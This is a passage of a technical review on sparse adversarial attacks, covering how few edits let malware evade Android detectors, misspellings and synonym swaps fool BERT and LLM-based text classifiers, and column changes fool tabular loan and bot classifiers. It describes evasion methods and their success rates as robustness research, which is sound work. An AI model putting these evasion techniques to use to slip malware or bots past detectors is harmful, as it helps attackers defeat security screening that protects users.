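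But the objection doesn't make the detectors safe. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that copies pieces of harmless apps into malware, where the copied code never runs. Excluding cases in which their software crashed, every malicious app it produced got past its target detector, whether the ordinary or the secure SVM. Evading the secure SVM required changing more features. They conclude that a limit on the number of changed features is less relevant to real programs, because an attacker who adds code that never runs has little reason to keep the number low.

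### Counting again on working apps

*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, June 2026) re-examined this evidence and presented a new attack that makes small edits instead of copying large pieces of code. Four of the researchers had also worked on the secure SVM. For each detector, the team took 100 malicious apps it had caught and measured how many features changed before each app got past it. They first had to repair the 2019 attack, because the original software produced only four altered apps out of 100 against the ordinary SVM and none against the secure one.

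| Attack | Ordinary SVM | Secure SVM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the feature list only | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| On apps, by Scano and colleagues | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| On apps, repaired 2019 attack, as planned | 5.0 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| On apps, repaired 2019 attack, as measured afterwards | 20.7 | 26.6 | 1.3 |

A detected app needs at least one change to escape, so an average of 1.0 means that a single feature was enough for nearly all 100 apps. That is fewer changes than the strongest attacks need on a typical photograph, and the detector is linear, so hidden layers can't explain its fragility. It was also more fragile than the ordinary SVM in the 2017 study, which still caught 60% of malware after two changes. The two studies used different apps and thresholds, so the learning method alone doesn't determine how many changes are needed.

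The last two rows show how much side effects can matter. The 2019 attack accounts for some of them when selecting code to copy, but not for those caused by importing everything that code depends on. On the ordinary SVM, it changed four times as many features as planned. The apps themselves changed even more than their feature lists. The repaired attack altered an average of 913.5 components per app and made the file 24% larger, compared with 8.6 components and 0.17% for the attack with small edits.

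Side effects also hide most of the benefit of even weights. When attackers edited the feature list directly, they had to change about six times as many features to fool the secure SVM as to fool the ordinary one. With the 2019 attack, the secure SVM raised the final count by only 28%, because copying even one piece of code changes many features, whatever their weights. With the finer edits, the secure SVM regained its full advantage. Pierazzi and colleagues were right that a count taken from the feature list can badly understate the changes in a real app, but the size of the error depends on the attacker's tools, and newer tools have eliminated it for these two detectors.

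### Whether the altered malware still runs

Flipping only a few features means little if the app no longer works. Pierazzi and colleagues designed their attack to preserve the malware's behaviour and checked that the altered apps installed and started on a simulated phone. Scano and colleagues applied a stricter test. They ran each original and its altered version on a real phone for four minutes, went through the same sequence of screens, and compared the system functions each called.

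All four apps from the original 2019 software installed, but none ran properly. After two repairs, all 50 tested apps ran without crashing, but many didn't call the same functions as before. The paper's table lists 32 that passed this comparison, while its text says 38. Scano and colleagues could test another attack, ADE, only through altered apps that its developers had released, and eight of 50 passed. Scano and colleagues' own attack passed on 46 of 50, and they attribute the four failures to the software used for unpacking and monitoring the apps.

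These figures come from researchers who tested rival attacks alongside their own, on a phone running Android 11, which came out after the 2019 paper. Some of the older apps might have run on the system their makers used. Passing the test isn't proof either, since malware can wait more than four minutes before doing harm. But the comparison is stricter than any test in the ten earlier attacks the paper reviews, none of which compared function calls, and it suggests that their published success rates are too high.

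The 2026 tests also show that the number of changes an attacker needs depends on what the attacker knows. Scano and colleagues tested an attacker who could only submit apps and read their scores, with a limit of 40 queries and 300 edits. The attack got past four detectors on 85% to 100% of apps, or an estimated 78% to 92% if only apps that still work are counted. The altered apps differed from the originals in more than 300 components on average, and an older attack under the same query limit changed thousands. Without the detector's weights, the attacker can't identify the one feature that would be enough, and so has to change many.

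With that many edits, spreading the weights evenly gave no measurable protection. On the older of two datasets, the attack succeeded on 96% of apps against the secure SVM and 94% against the ordinary one. On the newer dataset, the rates were 95% and 96%. Capping the weights reduces the effect of each change, which helps only if something else limits the number of changes. Neither file format does, and the altered apps were less than 1% larger than the originals. The newest apps in these tests date from 2022, so the results don't show how detectors trained on current malware would perform.

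## Text and tables: changing one word, one character or one column

Every flip of an Android feature is the same size, but a word can be replaced with any of thousands of others, and a table column can hold a category, a date or a sum of money. Changes to a sentence or a table row are still countable, but two single changes may have very different effects.

### Where to count an edit to a text

A network computes with numbers, so a program first splits the text into tokens, which may be characters, whole words or word pieces (common fragments such as "play" and "ing"). The program then replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. The basic version of BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018, uses 768 numbers per token.

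Suppose a review has 20 words, each of them one token, and the vocabulary contains 30,000 tokens. An attacker replaces one word. The number of changes depends on where we count:

| Where the change is counted | Entries in total | Entries changed |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence of words | 20 | 1 |
| A list per position, with 1 for the word used and 0 for all others | 600,000 | 2 |
| The embeddings | 15,360 | up to 768 |

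In the embeddings, replacing one token resembles a patch that exactly fills one tile of a vision transformer's input more than it resembles a few scattered pixels. It can change every number in that token's vector and none in the others. But the attacker can only choose vectors that belong to real tokens, whereas a patch can have any colours.

If an attacker slightly changes all 15,360 numbers representing a text, the result usually doesn't correspond to any sequence of words, so nobody could type it.

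A person counts an inserted letter as one edit, but it shifts all the later letters of the word by one place, so the original and changed words differ in several positions.

### One or two wrong letters

The best-known counts for text date from 2017 to 2019 and describe networks of that period. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a network that read news articles letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. The attack uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible letter swap would raise the network's error, then searches for effective combinations of swaps.

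In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the network switch an article's topic from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence in the wrong topic. On average, though, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters, probably around ten in an article of typical length. It succeeded on more than 90% of articles, even when the network had to be at least 90% confident of the wrong topic.

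Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared training on dense noise with training on sparse changes. Their attack succeeded on 98.2% of articles against the ordinary network and 87.4% against one trained with small noise on the embeddings. Training on letter swaps lowered the success rate to 69.3% when the gradient guided the swaps, but only to 95.6% when they were random. As with images, training on dense noise gave some protection against sparse changes, but training on well-chosen sparse changes gave more.

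Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tested classifiers that judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The attacker could make only one or two edits per sentence. Each edit could swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one or replace one with a letter from an adjacent key. The attacker could edit only words of at least four letters and could not change their first or last letters.

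| What the network reads | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

For one edit, Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted change until one fooled the classifier, so those accuracies are exact for these kinds of edit. For two edits, they kept the most damaging first edit and searched only for a second, so the true accuracies could be lower than reported.

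The median number of edits needed to make BERT misclassify a sentence is one if sentences it already got wrong count as zero. Among the sentences it originally got right, one edit was enough for just under half (49.3%), so the median is two.

Networks that read letters or word pieces coped worse with misspellings than networks that read whole words, even though a misspelt word keeps most of its letters. They turn nearly every misspelling into a different input, which gives the attacker more inputs to choose from. A network that reads whole words uses one "unknown" symbol for all the words outside its vocabulary. Most misspellings of "beautiful" become that symbol, so an attacker who misspells it can do little more than delete the word. In a letter-based network, a single edit can move a word's representation a long way. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the word with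 the nearest representation was "moral".

Adversarial training hardly helped BERT. Its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 47.0% under one edit and fell from 24.6% to 20.2% under two. Adding a separate network that predicted the intended words before the sentence reached BERT worked much better. Accuracy was then 75.0% under one edit, 68.0% under two and 88.3% on unaltered sentences. This network does not use the order of a word's internal letters, so swapping two of them has no effect. Like a median filter on an image, it removes many of the attacker's changes before classification.

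### A few words in a review

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces whole words and needs only the classifier's output scores. It deletes each word in turn to measure how much the scores change, then tries up to 50 close synonyms for the most influential word. A replacement must be the same part of speech and keep the sentence's estimated meaning close to the original. If no synonym changes the label, the attack keeps the one that most lowers the original label's score and moves on to the next most influential word.

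The table gives the results for BERT on 1,000 texts per dataset. The last column is the average share multiplied by the average length, so it is approximate.

| Texts | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 3 |
| News topics (AG's News) | 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 9 |
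| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 words | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 21 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 13 |

The full film reviews are nearly eleven times as long as the single sentences, but TextFooler changed only about four times as many words in them. That is closer to the factor of 3.3 expected if changes grew with the square root of length than to the factor of eleven expected if they grew in proportion to it. But two datasets are too few to establish how the number of changes grows with length, and TextFooler doesn't look for the smallest possible number of changes.

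Jin and colleagues also ran a control that was missing from the image experiments on the location of changed pixels. They changed the same share of words and chose synonyms the same way, but picked the words to replace at random. BERT's accuracy then fell only to 68.3% on film-review sentences and 80.8% on news, so most of the attack's success depends on which words it changes.

The positions of changed words are also easier to interpret than those of changed pixels. TextFooler picks words whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label, so the classifier was using them.

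### Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

If an attacker replaces "good" with "bad", the classifier should change its answer, because the meaning has changed. Synonyms can also change the meaning, though less. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, "contrived situations" becomes "engineered circumstances", which turns a criticism into something closer to a neutral description. The rest of the sentence is still plainly negative, but the attack has removed some of the evidence for a negative label.

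Jin and colleagues had people judge 100 film-review sentences altered to fool an LSTM, an older type of neural network. Two native English speakers did each task. The labels people gave to the original and altered sentences agreed in 92% of cases. The altered sentences scored 0.91 for similarity in meaning to the originals, on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar). For grammar, the originals scored 4.22 out of 5 and the altered sentences scored 4.01.

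If all the disagreements were real changes of sentiment and those attacks no longer counted as successes, the LSTM's accuracy under attack would be about 9% instead of 3.1%, still far below its original 80.7%. The ratings come from the team that built the attack and from very few judges, but they would have to be badly wrong to account for a drop this large.

Tests on other networks provide some evidence that doesn't depend on human raters. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the full film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a convolutional network, almost the same as its accuracy on unaltered reviews. So the altered reviews must still have contained enough evidence to identify their sentiment. This argument is weaker for single sentences, where the attack replaces a larger share of the words.

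How often such attacks succeed depends on how close the synonyms must be and how many words may be changed. Ebrahimi and colleagues required closer synonyms than TextFooler does and allowed only one or two replacements. They found only 41 adversarial sentences, equal to 2% of the sentences their sentiment classifier had labelled correctly. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports fewer changed words and fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler, but also reports that some of its replacements aren't synonyms either.

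Misspellings avoid most of this difficulty. Pruthi and colleagues found that 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones. On the news articles, the letter changes lowered human readers' median accuracy only from 87.5% to 85.7%. When one wrong letter reverses the classifier's answer but not the reader's, the classifier has clearly failed.

### Classifiers built from large language models

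A current text classifier may need no training for its particular task. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a large language model receives an instruction and a text and answers in ordinary words, and a program then converts the answer into a label. Its attack targets such classifiers, and an altered sentence counts as adversarial only if it keeps its original meaning. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) describes modern text classifiers and generative models as susceptible to adversarial inputs.

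We can't tell from susceptibility alone how many words an attacker must change, and the BERT figures are a poor guide to that number for large language models. These models were probably trained on far more misspellings and unusual synonyms than BERT, which may make single edits less harmful. But most of them, like BERT, split text into word pieces, so different misspellings still produce different inputs.

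The instruction also affects the percentage of words changed. Changing three words of a 20-word review alters 15% of the review, but only 3% of the full input if an 80-word instruction comes before the review. Studies of these classifiers therefore need to report the number of changed words and whether the attacker can edit the instruction.

### A loan application with six columns

In a table, even two changes to the same column may have little in common. Take an invented loan application on which a classifier decides whether the applicant is likely to repay:

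| Column | Value | Who can change it | What a change costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $12,000 | the applicant | a smaller loan |
| Term | 36 months | the applicant | more interest in total |
| Interest rate | 12% a year | the lender | not possible for the applicant |
| Monthly payment | $399 | nobody directly | follows from the first three |
| Yearly income | $40,000 | the applicant, by lying | forged papers and the risk of discovery |
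| Past defaults | 1 | the credit bureau | not possible in the short run |

L0 counts how many features change, so raising the stated income by $1 counts the same as raising it by $100,000. Asking for a smaller loan also counts the same as erasing a default, though the applicant can only do the first. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) mentions an attack that may change only one or two features of a table, and notes that in many applications some data can't be changed.

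Dependent columns distort the count in another way. If the applicant chooses 60 months instead of 36, the monthly payment falls to $267 and the total cost rises by about $1,670, so one decision changes two columns. If an attacker edits only the term, the columns no longer agree, and a simple check would reject the record.

Dense changes are no better suited to tables, because moving every column slightly could give a term of 36.4 months and 1.03 past defaults. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows that a standard gradient attack on census records produces data that visibly depart from the original distribution. The paper attributes this to norm limits that ignore the correlations between columns and the boundaries between categories.

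Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, propose limiting what the attacker spends instead of the distance between the original and altered records. They judge a change from an Android phone to an iPhone, for example, by its price. The attacker's possible gain also matters, because spending $300 to evade a fraud detector is worthwhile for a $2,000 transaction but not for a $200 one. They found that defences which treat all attacks as equally important can leave a system less robust against attackers who gain more from some attacks than from others.

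They also don't require the true label to stay the same, as long as the attacker can actually make the change. This makes sense for fraud, since a stolen payment is still stolen whatever device sends it. It suits loans less well, because an applicant who asks for less money may be more likely to repay.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses the L0 count, the number of columns an attack changes, but also measures how far the altered record lies from the original and how well it fits the dataset's usual distribution.

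### The cheapest evasion, with a proof

In tables, unlike photographs, the number of possible changes is sometimes small enough to find the true minimum needed to fool the classifier. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, did this for a linear classifier that detected automated Twitter accounts, or bots. They divided each numerical column into 20 ranges. One change moved a value to the next range up or down, or added or removed one of the apps the account used to post.

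Their program is a version of A*, a standard search method. For each altered account, it adds the number of changes made so far to a lower bound on the number still needed. The bound comes from the largest weight. Each change switches one yes-or-no input off and another on, so it can move the score by at most twice that weight. If the score has to fall by 3 and the largest weight is 0.5, at least three more changes are needed.

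The program always continues from the account with the lowest total. When that account passes as human, every other account in the queue has a total at least as high. The totals never overstate the real cost, so no permitted set of changes could evade the classifier at a lower cost.

For 41 accounts that the linear classifier had identified as bots, changing the label to human took a minimum of 2.2 changes on average. Making the classifier at least 75% confident that the account was human took 3.9. A much faster search that kept only the best candidate at each step also found the minimum for changing the label of every account.

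The count of 2.2 does not account for the price of each change or for which changes an attacker can make. Kulynych and colleagues let the attacker buy tweets and replies at about $2 each, and likes and retweets at $0.025 each. The attacker could raise only four of the columns and lower none. Under these limits, evasion was possible for 70% of the accounts, at a minimum cost that ranged from $0.02 to $281.60 and averaged $35.70. At the higher confidence level, it was possible for only 19%.

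Decision trees, which are common on tables, also make it possible to determine exactly whether changing one column can change the prediction. A tree compares columns with fixed thresholds, so its output can take only a limited number of values as one column varies. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) uses this to search all inputs that differ from the original in a single feature.

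When an attacker can change more columns, *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) counts how many trees the attacker could affect. Suppose 5 of 101 trees are already wrong and, for any two columns, at most 40 of the other trees use either one. Changing two columns can then make at most 45 trees wrong, so the majority vote stays correct.

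### Attacks that respect the rules of the table

Neural networks for tables are harder to analyse exactly, so researchers test them with attacks. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) combined a gradient attack with an evolutionary search and tested five network designs on five datasets. Every altered record had to obey the rules of its dataset. In the phishing data, for example, the host name can't be longer than the whole web address. In the credit data, the attacker could not change the 19 features that the lender controls.

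The next table shows accuracy on the credit data. The attack started from rejected loans that the network had classified correctly.

| Network | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
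| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, the networks had similar accuracy on unaltered records but differed widely in their resistance to attack. After adversarial training, TabTransformer and RLN recovered most of their accuracy under attack, while STG and TabNet failed even on unaltered records.

Without adversarial training, STG resisted the attack best, perhaps because it learns to use only some of the columns, as the linear examples would suggest. But RLN also produces sparse networks, and its accuracy fell to zero.

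The benchmark limits the L2 size of a change to 0.5, so these results don't show how many columns an attacker needs to change. If each column runs from 0 to 1, an attacker can change one column by half its range, or all 28 columns (the paper's main feature count) by about 9% of their range each.

The L2 limit may also explain why, surprisingly, every network kept at least 92% accuracy on Windows malware without any defence. Flipping a yes-or-no feature is a change of L2 size 1, which is over the limit, so the attacker couldn't flip even one. A few such flips are enough to defeat the Android detectors. Simonetto and colleagues point instead to rules that involve most of the 24,222 features, and both causes may contribute.

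Ignoring a table's rules about which records are possible can make a classifier look more or less robust than it is. Simonetto and colleagues find that it makes networks look too robust, presumably because their scoring counts an impossible record as a failed attack. Kulynych and colleagues found that it made classifiers look too fragile when they measured distances to the decision boundary without checking whether a real account could lie there. The true minimum distance was up to 26 times as large as the unrestricted measurement.

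More recent networks seem to have the same problem. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports poor robustness for TabPFNv2 and TabICL, pretrained networks that learn a new table from examples in their input. How vulnerable a network is depends on the data, although the paper describes the attack used in TabularBench as having shown all deep tabular networks to be vulnerable. RLN got every attacked loan wrong but kept 94.1% accuracy on botnet traffic.

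### Whether one column in six is too few

An attacker who changes one of the six loan columns alters 17% of the input. The same share of an ImageNet picture would be more than 8,000 pixels.

| Input | Typical changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photograph, channel values | 5 to 24 of 150,528 | at most 0.016% |
| Full film review, words | about 13 of 215 | 6.1% |
| Twitter account, columns | at most 2.2 of 12 on average | at most 18% |
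| Loan application, columns | 1 of 6 | 17% |

The larger shares don't mean that text and table classifiers are more robust. Neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another, so a photograph still shows a dog after 24 channel values have changed. But a table's column for past defaults may hold information that no other column contains. If someone changes it from one to zero, a careful loan officer might also approve the application. In that case the classifier was right to rely on the column, and the error came from accepting a false entry.

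A one-column failure is better evidence of brittleness if the change should not have mattered. For example, a classifier might approve an applicant with an income of $40,000 but reject an otherwise identical applicant with an income of $41,000. If the $1,000 rise instead turns a rejection into an approval, the applicant may only have been close to the threshold. To tell these cases apart, researchers need the size and direction of the change and someone's judgement of the altered record, but L0 only counts how many columns changed.

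Testing the same changes on other classifiers also helps show whether they exploit a peculiarity of the original one. Kulynych and colleagues took the smallest changes that let bots evade their Twitter classifier and tried them on four other models trained on the same data. These changes fooled each model on between 38% and 74% of accounts, so many of them did exploit a peculiarity of the original classifier. Larger changes, which made the original classifier at least 75% confident in its wrong answer, fooled the other models on 84% to 100% of accounts. Kulynych and colleagues suggest that the additional changes made the bots resemble real human accounts. If so, the models were all relying on much the same evidence, and better training on the same columns might not help.
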